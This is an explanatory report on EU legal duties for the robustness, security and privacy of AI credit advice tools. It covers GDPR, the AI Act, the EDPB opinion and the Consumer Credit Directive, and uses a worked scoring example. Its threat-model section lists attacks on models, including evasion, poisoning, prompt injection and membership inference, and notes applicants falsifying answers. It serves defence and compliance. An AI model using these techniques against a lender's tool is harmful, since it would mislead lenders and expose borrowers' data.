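# Security and robustness duties for AI credit advice tools

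## How an AI credit advice tool works and what can go wrong

Credit advice is an individual recommendation of one or more credit products, based on a consumer's needs and finances. It differs from general product information, which leaves the consumer to decide which product fits, and from granting the loan, which is a separate decision by the lender. An AI credit advice tool automates the advice: it collects the consumer's answers to questions, estimates what they can afford and how likely they are to repay, and then recommends a loan or advises against one.

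The case for such tools is largely about cost. Proper advice takes trained staff a long time, and German consumer advocates report that people who want to borrow 1,000 or 2,000 euros usually get an overdraft instead of advice. But a tool that handles many people's finances, and can steer them into years of debt, has to work as intended even when someone tries to make it fail. *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026), a legal study from the Hamburg Institute for Responsible Finance, recommends that banks check whether the model follows its design and carry out "rigorous testing for state-of-the-art attacks". The study bases its description of banking practice on interviews with eleven experts, many from German cooperative banks and consumer advice centres. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ also tried to interview an online credit platform, without success.

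### From the first question to the loan application

German law divides credit advice into exploration, assessment and recommendation. The sequence began as a rule for mortgage advice, and the new EU Consumer Credit Directive extends it to ordinary consumer loans from 20 November 2026.

A hypothetical consumer wants to borrow 5,000 euros to replace a broken car. She takes home 2,400 euros a month and spends 840 euros of it repaying existing debts. In the exploration, the dialogue component establishes who she is and asks how much she needs, for what purpose, over what period, and whether she wants the right to defer instalments or repay early. It then asks about her job, household, income, spending and debts. The dialogue can be a fixed form or a chatbot built on a language model. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ want consumers to be able to ask the tool their own questions, which favours the chatbot.

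The tool also uses data from sources other than her answers. The bank may already hold a credit history on her, and with her consent the tool can read her account transactions. It also retrieves her outstanding debts from a credit database, and she can correct them. For everyday living costs, the software usually enters a lump sum, which consumer advice centres object to because some households spend far less than others. Current programs also check her answers against each other. If she owns no home and enters no rent, she has to explain why, for instance by stating that she lives with a partner rent-free. The next step therefore uses a mix of figures supported by outside evidence and figures based only on her answers.

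The assessment starts by subtracting debts, rent and living costs from her income. Suppose her rent is 600 euros, the lump sum for living costs is 700, and she has 260 euros left after these and her debts. A loan of 5,000 euros over 24 months at 8 percent interest costs about 226 euros a month, which leaves her about 34 euros. Over 36 months the instalment falls to about 157 euros, but she pays roughly 210 euros more in interest. The legal standard also requires realistic assumptions about what could happen to her during the loan, such as the end of a fixed-term job, a separation or an illness. According to the consumer advocates and a credit broker in the Hamburg interviews, advisers mention these risks, if at all, when they are selling payment protection insurance.

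Next comes the scoring model, the trained component that estimates the probability that a borrower will default. The predominant technique in lending is still logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The lender fits the weights to past applications and their outcomes, so earlier lending practice carries over into new estimates. Real models use many inputs. The US loan records that Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used to study manipulation by applicants have 28 features per loan. A model with two inputs is enough to show the mechanics:

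z = −1.0 − 0.8 × (net monthly income in thousand euros) + 3.0 × (debt ratio)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The numbers in this model are invented, and no bank uses it. The debt ratio is the share of net monthly income that goes on repaying existing debts, here 840 / 2,400 = 0.35. z is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. For this consumer z = −1.0 − 1.92 + 1.05 = −1.87, which gives a 13.4 percent probability of default. The weights have the expected signs. An extra thousand euros of monthly income multiplies the odds of default by e^−0.8, or about 0.45, and an extra ten percentage points of debt ratio multiplies them by about 1.35.

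Product matching then compares these results with the bank's range of loans. The example tool recommends a standard loan only when the probability of default is below 10 percent, which corresponds to a z below about −2.20. Her probability is 13.4 percent, so the tool does not recommend a standard loan, even though she passed the affordability calculation. The two results can differ because that calculation shows whether the instalment fits her budget today, while the score reflects how often borrowers with similar figures failed to repay in the past.

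In the last step, the tool must either recommend one or more suitable credit agreements or inform the consumer that it cannot recommend any. Many lenders suggest a smaller amount at this point. German law does not require the lender to give reasons, but Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ argue that a decision without reasons is useless to most people, and they recommend providing an explanation and a table of alternatives.

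She can still apply for the loan against the advice. The lender then checks her creditworthiness, and only a negative result bars it from lending. The check can also put her in a higher risk class and raise the interest rate, so even a favourable recommendation does not guarantee the loan or its terms. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, brought a case against the personal finance company Credit Karma for telling consumers they were "pre-approved" for cards and loans. Many of them applied, were refused and had their credit scores damaged. The FTC alleges that the company had tested the wording and knew that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than "excellent" odds of approval.

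### Why one product usually does both jobs

Advice and lending are legally separate activities, but software usually combines them. Both need largely the same data, so a bank that has asked about income, rent and debts for the advice has little reason to ask again for the credit check. Speed is another reason to combine them. A cooperative bank in Germany can offer a consumer loan from another cooperative bank, which may take up to a week to decide, or from a partner bank whose program decides at once, and many customers choose the faster option. In the online version, the consumer uses the program alone, and the whole process is automatic, including the credit decision.

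American companies are moving the same combination into chatbots. Credit Karma's *Less Debt, More Clarity, and a Plan for Your Paycheck* describes an assistant that draws up a debt consolidation plan from a member's balances, monthly capacity and goals, then shows loan offers with the odds of approval and a way to apply. Credit Karma's parent company, Intuit, and the credit bureau Experian both offer loan matching inside ChatGPT. According to Financial IT's *Experian Brings Personal Loan Shopping to ChatGPT With New AI-Powered Experience*, Experian's app uses lenders' actual criteria and data that consumers have agreed to share. These are the companies' own descriptions of what they offer, and they aren't evidence of how well the tools advise.

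Consumer advocates in the Hamburg interviews described much of today's bank advice as sales talk in disguise, and a tool that earns money when the consumer applies for a loan has the same conflict of interest. Combining advice and the loan application in one tool also makes manipulation more rewarding, since a false answer in the advice stage can lead directly to a loan. A tool that assesses creditworthiness also falls into a stricter class under the EU AI Act than one that only advises.

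### Accuracy, robustness, security and privacy

A credit advice tool can fail without being attacked. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models giving investment advice based their recommendations mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely ignored the rest of their situation. The study covers investment rather than credit, and it leaves open whether the advice would improve in a longer conversation where the model gathers information itself. The same failure would still be serious in a credit tool, because whether credit is suitable depends on the client's needs, budget and risks taken together.

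That is a problem of accuracy. The scoring model is accurate if, among many borrowers with an estimated default risk of 13.4 percent, about 13 in every hundred default, and if riskier borrowers get higher estimates than safer ones. The tool as a whole is accurate if the loan it recommends suits the person.

Robustness here concerns accidental error and change. Suppose the consumer forgets to list a monthly instalment of 120 euros on a zero-interest purchase. Her debt ratio drops from 0.35 to 0.30 and the estimate from 13.4 to 11.7 percent. A robust tool limits the damage from such slips, for example by comparing her list of debts with a credit database. It also has to cope with drift, which is change over time in applicants or the economy that makes a model less accurate. If rents and energy prices rise, the old weights and the old lump sum for living costs both make the tool's results too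 optimistic.

Security concerns deliberate attacks. If she leaves out the 120 euros on purpose, the model receives the same input and returns the same 11.7 percent. But honest mistakes go in all directions and partly cancel out over many applicants, while an attacker looks for an error that works in their favour and repeats it. A bank that has tested its tool only with random typing errors therefore knows little about how well it resists attack.

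Privacy here concerns the people whose records were used to train the scoring model. They may never have used the advice tool, and an attack can expose their data without changing any recommendation. Encrypting the data during training does not fully protect them, because the finished model's outputs can still reveal information about them.

A model that returned 15 percent for everyone would be unaffected by typing errors and false answers and would reveal almost nothing about its training data, but it would be useless for advice. A test result for one of these properties is weak evidence about the others.

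The literature does not use "robustness" and related terms consistently. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It links robustness to withstanding attacks and leaves accidental flaws out of its scope. Niewzwaag and colleagues apply the word to unexpected, noisy and hostile inputs. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* includes performance in varying conditions under "accuracy and reliability", lists data security and privacy separately, and reserves "resilience" for how a system fails when its underlying infrastructure is compromised. A supplier's statement that its tool is "robust" therefore means little until the supplier explains what the tool can withstand.

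### Who might attack, and with what access

Security testing begins with a threat model, a written statement of who may attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change or query. NIST sorts attackers' goals into three groups: disrupting the service (availability), making the model give wrong results (integrity), and extracting information about the training data or the model (privacy). Applying this approach to a credit advice tool produces a list of plausible attackers rather than known cases.

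| Attacker | What they may want | What they can change or query |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A favourable recommendation, a larger loan or a lower rate | Their own answers and documents |
| Broker | Commission on completed loans | The answers of many clients, with the results for comparison |
| Outsider with query access | Personal data, a copy of the model, or disruption | Made-up profiles entered through a public website |
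| Insider | Favours for associates, data to sell, or sabotage | Training data, code or model settings, depending on the job |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Influence over many banks at once, or their data | The model, its code or its training data before delivery |

How much an applicant can manipulate the result depends on which answers the bank verifies. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their simulated applicants change income, debt ratio, credit card balances, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode, and held everything else fixed. A lender that reads income from account transactions and debts from a credit database prevents applicants from falsifying several of these. Applicants can still lie about the purpose of the loan, since a bank has no way to verify how they will spend the money. Honest consumers need a clear explanation of a refusal, but dishonest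 ones can use it to learn which answer to change.

Local cooperative banks in Germany run consumer credit software from a partner bank and have no influence over it, so a corrupted model would reach all of them at once. The partner bank may in turn depend on other firms for the language model, training data and cloud servers.

A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, which in the example are the weights −0.8 and 3.0 and the 10 percent limit. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the normal interface, and it justifies white-box tests as a way to examine the worst case. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows some of the internals. For example, a former employee might remember which inputs the model uses but not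 their weights. A black-box attacker learns far more from a tool that displays "13.4 percent" than from one that displays "not recommended".

The main families of attack are these:

- Evasion: changing the inputs at the time of use so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants.
- Poisoning: corrupting the training data or a supplied model so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Prompt injection: placing text in a conversation or document that a language model treats as an instruction.
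- Membership inference: working out from a model whether a given person's record was in its training data.
- Model inversion: using a model's outputs or parameters to recover personal attributes or typical training records.
- Reconstruction: recovering actual training records from a model.
- Model extraction: building a working copy of a model from its answers.

Ordinary computer crime, such as stealing a password or breaking into the server that holds the loan files, also threatens the tool. NIST leaves such crime to conventional cybersecurity, but a bank has to defend against both it and attacks on the model itself. An intruder who copies the model's files from a server gains white-box knowledge of the model.

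## Which rules require robustness, and of whom

In the Hamburg study, Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ treat testing against state-of-the-art attacks as a legal duty. They write that controllers "must ensure" that the tool is robust, to protect consumers' financial data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is the party that decides why and how to process personal data, which for a credit advice tool is normally the bank. Besides a design check and the attack tests, Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ expect the controller to keep documentation, partly so that the model gives reliable recommendations.

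The footnotes to these sentences cite paragraphs 54 to 56 of the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), not the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and its opinions are guidance, not legislation. Whether a bank has a legal duty to test therefore depends on what those paragraphs cover and on what the law requires without them.

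### What the EDPB wrote about attack tests

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and how a company could prove that its model does. Paragraphs 54 to 56 of the EDPB's answer set out what a data protection authority should examine when a controller claims that its model is anonymous. The authority should check whether the developers built the model as planned and under effective engineering governance, which audits and code reviews can help to show. It should also consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the controller's tests, and read the documentation.

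The EDPB calls its list non-prescriptive and non-exhaustive. It accepts other approaches that protect people equally well, and says that the presence or absence of an item does not determine whether a model is anonymous. The Hamburg study turns this guide for authorities into an instruction to banks and extends it beyond anonymity to the reliability of recommendations.

The EDPB's list of "state-of-the-art attacks" covers only attacks that extract personal data. It names membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction, attribute inference (working out an unknown characteristic of a person), exfiltration, and regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training data. It omits evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, which makes sense for assessing anonymity, because an applicant who lies about her debts learns nothing about the people in the training data. But a bank could run every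 test on the list and still not know whether a false answer produces a favourable recommendation. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the controller tested.

The Hamburg passage comes from a discussion of legitimate interests, a legal ground that lets a controller use personal data without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh its interest. Good safeguards make it easier for a bank to justify training a model on customer records. This gives the bank a sound reason to test, but the passage doesn't establish a general duty to do so.

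### The duties in the GDPR itself

Six GDPR provisions are a firmer basis because they are binding and apply whether or not a bank claims its model is anonymous.

| Provision | What it requires | What follows for a credit advice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Appropriate security for personal data | The bank must protect the consumer's answers, the loan files used for training, and the model if it contains personal data |
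| Article 5(2) | The controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies | A supplier's bare assurance is not enough |
| Article 24 | Measures that suit the risk, with reviews and updates where necessary | Retraining the model can make earlier checks obsolete |
| Article 25 | Data protection by design and by default | Protection has to shape the choice of training data, method and outputs |
| Article 32 | Security that takes account of the state of the art, cost and risk, with regular testing of the measures | The duty also binds a processor, such as a cloud firm that handles data on the bank's instructions |
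| Article 35 | A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing | The bank must analyse the risks to people and plan measures against them |

These provisions allow two readings of the Hamburg recommendation. On the narrow reading, the attack tests matter only when a controller claims that its model is anonymous. The EDPB wrote the list of tests for disputes over that claim, addressed it to authorities and allowed controllers to bring other evidence. A bank that treats its scoring model as personal data makes no such claim, so it does not need the list.

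On the broad reading, that bank needs the tests even more. If borrowers' data may be inside the model, the model falls under Article 32, and the bank must regularly test whether its security measures work. Access controls and encryption do not stop someone from extracting data through ordinary queries. An authority checking whether the bank had tested for this would probably start with the attacks the EDPB has already named. The EDPB connects its paragraph on documentation to Articles 5, 24, 25, 30 and 35, and applies those articles to training even when the aim is anonymisation.

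The broad reading is better for attacks that expose personal data, although the duty then comes from Article 32, not the opinion. Article 32 leaves the choice of tests open, so a small internal model may need fewer tests than a model with a public interface. The broad reading is weaker for attacks that change a recommendation. Article 32 mentions the integrity and resilience of processing systems, and an attacker who alters stored loan records to poison a model clearly breaches the security of personal data. But an applicant who enters false figures about herself does not tamper with anyone's records, so the GDPR offers little basis for a duty to test against her, and that duty has to come from another source.

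### When a model counts as anonymous

A bank has good reasons to claim that its model is anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so the bank could share the model more freely. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ point out that if a former customer has the right to have her data erased and the model contains that data, the bank may have to retrain the model without it. The bank would avoid this problem if the model were anonymous.

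According to the EDPB, a trained model is not always anonymous, even though it consists only of numbers. Training can leave information about people "absorbed" in the parameters, where no name is visible but a suitable technique can still recover the information. Models built to reveal data about the people they learned from, such as a model that imitates one person's voice, are not anonymous. A scoring model is built to estimate the risk of new applicants, so its anonymity needs to be assessed individually.

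The assessment covers whether someone could extract a borrower's data from the model itself, including by statistical inference, or obtain it from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident. The model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each is insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessor has to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the controller or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the training data and method, who can reach the model, what other information an attacker could get, the time and money required, and the available technology.

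The example model from the previous section has three parameters, −1.0, −0.8 and 3.0. If a bank fitted them to 50,000 past loans, they could hold little detail about any one borrower. A language model with billions of parameters, adapted to the bank's old advice conversations, could hold far more. The EDPB therefore treats the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters as relevant evidence. It also allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, and an internal one that only employees can reach. A credit advice tool often falls between the two, because the model stays on the bank's server but anyone can query it through a website.

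If the documentation does not convince the authority that the measures were effective, the authority may conclude that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The voluntary list therefore has consequences for a bank that claims its model is anonymous. Even a successful claim covers only the model, so the consumer's income, debts and recommendation remain personal data each time she uses the tool.

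### The draft anonymisation guidelines and the proposed GDPR changes

The opinion relies on anonymisation criteria from 2014. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would update them. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and has not yet adopted a final version.

In the draft, the EDPB follows the Court of Justice of the EU, which held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose a partner bank trains a scoring model and gives a copy to a local cooperative bank. The partner bank still has the loan files and may be able to connect the model to a particular borrower. The local bank may have no realistic way to do so, in which case the model is anonymous for the local bank alone. This argument fails if the local bank only processes data on the partner bank's behalf, because anonymity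 then depends on whether the partner bank can identify borrowers. It also fails if the local bank is likely to pass the model to someone who could identify them.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for judging whether data are anonymous. No Record Isolation means that the data contain no combination of values unique to one person. No Linkage means that nobody can connect the data with other data about the same person. No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and failing any one leads to further analysis. No Inference is the most important criterion for a scoring model, because a model usually contains parameters and no separate records.

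A bank cannot satisfy that criterion just by releasing totals instead of individual records. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the combined pay of its engineers, 550,000 euros. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form a team paid 480,000 euros in total. Anyone with both the published total and the report can work out that the sixth earns 70,000 euros.

To decide whether a conclusion about a person comes from their data, the EDPB compares a model trained on the original dataset with one trained on the same dataset without that person's records. If the conclusion can be drawn equally well from both models, it reflects the population and not the person's records. Suppose a bank trains a model with and without a former borrower's defaulted loan. If both versions estimate her risk at about 13 percent, the estimate reveals nothing from her record. If the estimate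 is 40 percent with her record and 13 percent without it, the model trained on her record contains information about her.

The draft applies this reasoning to lending. A bank learns from an anonymised set of old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and applies the pattern to a new applicant. The conclusion affects the applicant, but it does not make the old dataset personal data, because the applicant was never in it. This supports the view that a model can be anonymous while scoring new applicants, as long as it does not also reveal something about past borrowers.

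The draft is stricter in other respects. The EDPB cautions controllers against arguing that nobody has a motive to identify the borrowers. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, and even illegal methods matter if there is enough evidence of a concrete risk. An attack that works on a single person in a large dataset can defeat a claim of anonymity. The EDPB recommends repeating the assessment periodically because it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of known techniques.

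The legislature may change the definition of personal data. In its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed writing elements of the *SRB* judgment into the GDPR. The EDPB opposed this, according to *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The member states announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the GDPR changes were only planned as of 17 November 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, the running coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org. For now, banks have to work with the existing definition and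 the Court's reading of it.

### Which credit advice tools are high-risk

The EU AI Act is a product safety law, and it treats robustness as a property of the system itself. Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity rules apply only to high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest product requirements. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and one entry covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" or to establish their credit score.

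A tool that combines advice with lending is on the list because its process runs from the recommendation through the application to a creditworthiness assessment. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ conclude that the whole system, including the dialogue, is then high-risk. They consider that a standalone advice tool generally is not high-risk, because it has no such link to the lending decision.

What the tool does should matter more than whether the bank calls it advice or lending. The example tool estimates a consumer's probability of default before making a recommendation. Even if a bank offered it without any way to apply for a loan, its scoring model would still evaluate her creditworthiness, and the wording of the annex would arguably still cover the tool. It is much easier to argue that a tool falls outside the category if it only subtracts her expenses from her income and compares the result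 with an instalment.

Having a human adviser make the final decision does not necessarily change a tool's classification. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation, as credit scoring clearly does.

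The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed the deadline. Such guidelines help companies classify their systems but do not bind the courts.

The dispute over logistic regression raises the more basic question of whether the most common type of scoring model is AI at all. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs. In its guidelines on that definition, the Commission excludes certain systems that do not go beyond basic data processing, and it names logistic regression among the established methods. Some bank experts in the Hamburg interviews also thought that logistic regression fell outside the Act. But BaFin, the German financial supervisor, counts it as machine learning and, in credit assessment, as AI.

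Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ question the Commission's reasoning because it depends partly on how long a method has been in use, and deep learning has also been in use for years. The passage they quote is also about mathematical optimisation methods, while a scoring model predicts how people will behave. They advise lenders to treat logistic regression as AI until a court decides.

The exclusion would be of limited help for many new tools, because a chatbot built on a language model is an AI system even if the scoring model behind it is a simple formula. The bank would have to argue that only the formula assesses creditworthiness and that the chatbot just collects answers. That is harder to argue once the chatbot interprets an unclear answer about income or decides which debts to ask about.

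Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ recommend that banks follow the high-risk requirements even for tools outside that category. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct based on those requirements, and the researchers expect national courts to use them as a benchmark in liability cases. The Act itself does not impose Article 15 on a standalone tool that is not high-risk.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

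The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer uses it. Providers must ensure that high-risk systems meet Article 15. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and, if they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A bank that builds and uses a tool has both sets of duties. When local cooperative banks use software from a central institution, the institution is the provider and the banks are deployers.

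Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. A local bank that relabels a supplier's credit tool as its own "loan assistant" runs this risk, although the parties can allocate the duties differently by contract.
- It makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk. Adjusting a setting that the instructions leave to the user is ordinary use. Replacing the scoring model with one trained on the bank's own loans may well be substantial, unless the original provider planned and assessed that change in advance.
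- It changes the intended purpose so that a system becomes high-risk. A bank would do this if it bought a general chatbot and used it to assess creditworthiness, or if it connected a simple advice tool to its loan approval process.

The third situation is easy to overlook because the bank does not have to change any code. If a project team adds an "apply now" button and feeds the advice results into the credit check, the bank could change from the deployer of an ordinary tool to the provider of a high-risk one.

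The provider of a language model has separate duties under the Act if the model is among the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It must ensure adequate cybersecurity and carry out adversarial testing. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that these providers have no matching duty to make their models robust against accidental errors. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model from a large, regulated AI company copes well with unclear or contradictory answers from consumers.

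### The new date and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Hamburg study, which reflects the law as of October 2025. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act became law in 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design is significantly changed. A bank could therefore run an old scoring system for years without meeting Article 15, although the GDPR would still apply.

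One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The AI Act sets general requirements and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to use them, but if a provider follows an accepted standard, its system is presumed to comply. The Commission asked for standards on robustness and cybersecurity by 30 April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and Nolte and colleagues expected the work to take a few more years. Without an accepted standard, each provider has to decide what level of robustness is appropriate and be ready to defend its choice.

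### Article 15, clause by clause

Nolte and colleagues analysed the text that the EU adopted in 2024, and the quotations here follow that version.

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Of the main terms, the Act defines only "performance". Nolte and colleagues are unsure whether "lifecycle" covers only the time in use or also design and development. They also find no measure of consistency. Researchers could measure how much a model's accuracy varies over time, but the Act does not specify how much variation is acceptable.

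The paragraph applies to the whole system, while most machine learning research tests individual models. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component and then combine the results. For the example tool, this would mean testing the dialogue, the connection to the credit database, the scoring model and the product matching. If the chatbot records 840 euros of debt repayments as 480, even a scoring model that passes every test cannot correct the error.

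Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, and under paragraph 3, the provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metrics, and could make a weak model look robust by reporting only overall accuracy. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 borrowers, 50 of whom default, and the model flags 40 of those 50. If an attack then lets 25 of the 40 pass as safe, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points, but the share of defaulters detected drops from 80 to 30 percent.

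Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with it, such as a consumer forgetting a monthly instalment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup plans, such as passing the conversation to a human adviser when the credit database is unavailable. "As resilient as possible" seems stricter than the "appropriate" level in paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating paragraph 4 as the more specific rule, but add that the provider must still balance robustness against the Act's other requirements and may accept some remaining risk.

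The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn while in use. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If a model wrongly rejects a group of applicants, the lender therefore gets no repayment data from them that would correct the mistake, and retraining can reinforce it. The clause does not mention models that stay fixed after training, although their decisions can also change who applies. Nolte and colleagues derive a duty for those models from the general accuracy requirement in paragraph 1.

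Paragraph 5 is about deliberate attacks. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". This list covers much more than the EDPB's:

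| Attack | On the EDPB's list for anonymity | In Article 15(5) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | Yes, by name |
| Poisoning | No | Yes, by name |
| Prompt injection | No | Not by name, but it uses inputs that make a model err |
| Membership inference, inversion and reconstruction | Yes | Yes, as confidentiality attacks |
| Model extraction | No | Yes, as a confidentiality attack |

Several points in Article 15 remain unclear. Nolte and colleagues found no established meaning for "model flaws" and suggest reading the term as weaknesses that make attacks possible. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4 and Article 32 of the GDPR also require organisational measures. The EU Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity includes accidents as well as attacks, yet a certificate under that law can count as proof of the cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

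Read literally, the words "unauthorised third parties" in the first sentence of paragraph 5 would exclude some of the most plausible attackers of a credit advice tool. A consumer who uses the tool is authorised to do so, even if she lies to it. The same may be true of a broker with an account, and an employee of the bank is hardly a third party. But the later reference to inputs designed to cause a mistake has no such limit, and a provider that ignored dishonest applicants would have difficulty showing that its measures suit the risks. Paragraph 4 may also cover false answers, since an inconsistency between the consumer's list of debts and the credit database is the same whether she forgot a debt or hid it.

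Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process and test the system before it goes into use. Article 15 does not prescribe particular tests. Together, the two articles come closest to the rule that the Hamburg study describes, but they bind the provider rather than every controller. They cover only high-risk systems, and for credit tools they apply from December 2027.

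### What "state of the art" means in law

In law, "state of the art" is a less demanding standard than in machine learning research, where it means the best result published so far. Article 8 of the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, the EDPB writes of "widely known" attacks, and Article 32 of the GDPR lets a controller weigh the state of the art against the cost of a measure and the risk to people. A bank should know the established attacks and the usual defences, but it does not have to reproduce every new attack in the research literature.

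The phrase also applies to different things: security measures in Article 32 and attacks in the EDPB's opinion. A bank that installs a modern defence but tests it only against outdated attacks would satisfy the phrase as Article 32 uses it, but not as the opinion does.

In both uses, the appropriate level changes over time. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must reassess it regularly, because the Act treats risk management as a continuous process. They also accept that no provider can foresee every attack or guarantee complete protection against a known one. The legal test is therefore whether the provider chose reasonable measures for the risks and kept them up to date. A successful attack does not by itself prove a breach of duty, and a test report from 2024 may be weak evidence of compliance in 2027.

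### The advice standards of the Consumer Credit Directive

The duty to make a suitable recommendation comes from Article 16 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, not from the GDPR or Article 15 of the AI Act. The directive does not require banks to give advice, and in Germany credit advice remains voluntary except in certain overdraft cases. A bank that does advise must meet the directive's standards, whether a person or a program gives the advice.

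Besides the exploration and the realistic view of future risks described in the previous section, the adviser must use up-to-date information, consider a sufficiently large number of loans from its range, and act in the consumer's best interests. The consumer must also receive a record of the recommendation on paper or in another durable form. Before the advice begins, the bank must disclose what the advice costs and whether it considers only its own products.

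Some failures of robustness would also breach Article 16, although it does not mention robustness or attacks. If an insider changes the product matching so that the tool always recommends the most expensive loan, the bank is no longer acting in the consumer's best interests. If the lump sum for living costs is years out of date, the assessment does not use current information. These duties apply even to a standalone tool outside the high-risk category, and they have applied since 20 November 2026, a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules.

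The duties differ when the consumer provides false information. Article 18 of the directive, on creditworthiness assessments, requires lenders to verify the information appropriately, using independent documents where necessary. Article 16, on advice, contains no such clause. A bank with a combined tool therefore has a clear duty to check important answers before it lends, while the provider of a standalone tool can rely more heavily on what the consumer enters.

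### Who pays when the advice causes a loss

Suppose an attacker manipulates the example tool so that it recommends the 24-month loan to a consumer who cannot afford it. She pays about 427 euros in interest, falls behind with her rent and owes late fees. The new Product Liability Directive at first looks like a good basis for a claim. It applies to products, expressly including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. A court must also presume a defect if the claimant proves that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ count the requirements of the AI Act among these.

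The consumer's claim fails because the directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as interest, late fees and the cost of an unsuitable loan. Proving that the tool breached Article 15 would not help her under this directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, and its recitals exclude violations of privacy and discrimination as such. She might have a claim if over-indebtedness led to a medically recognised illness, but she would have to prove that the defect caused it.

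A consumer with a purely financial loss may have a claim under national contract law, which can make the bank liable for poor advice, or in some cases under tort law. The GDPR also entitles her to compensation, including for non-material harm, if a breach of that regulation caused her damage, but this fits a data leak better than a bad recommendation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault, but withdrew it in February 2025. The consumer therefore usually has to prove what went wrong inside a system that she cannot inspect.

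Public penalties do not depend on a customer's loss. Under the GDPR, fines for breaching the security and impact assessment duties can reach 10 million euros or 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits rise to 20 million euros or 4 percent for breaches of the basic principles in Article 5. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that does not meet Article 15 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover. Bank supervisors also have powers over a lender's systems and suppliers.

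## Applicants who change their answers to get a better result

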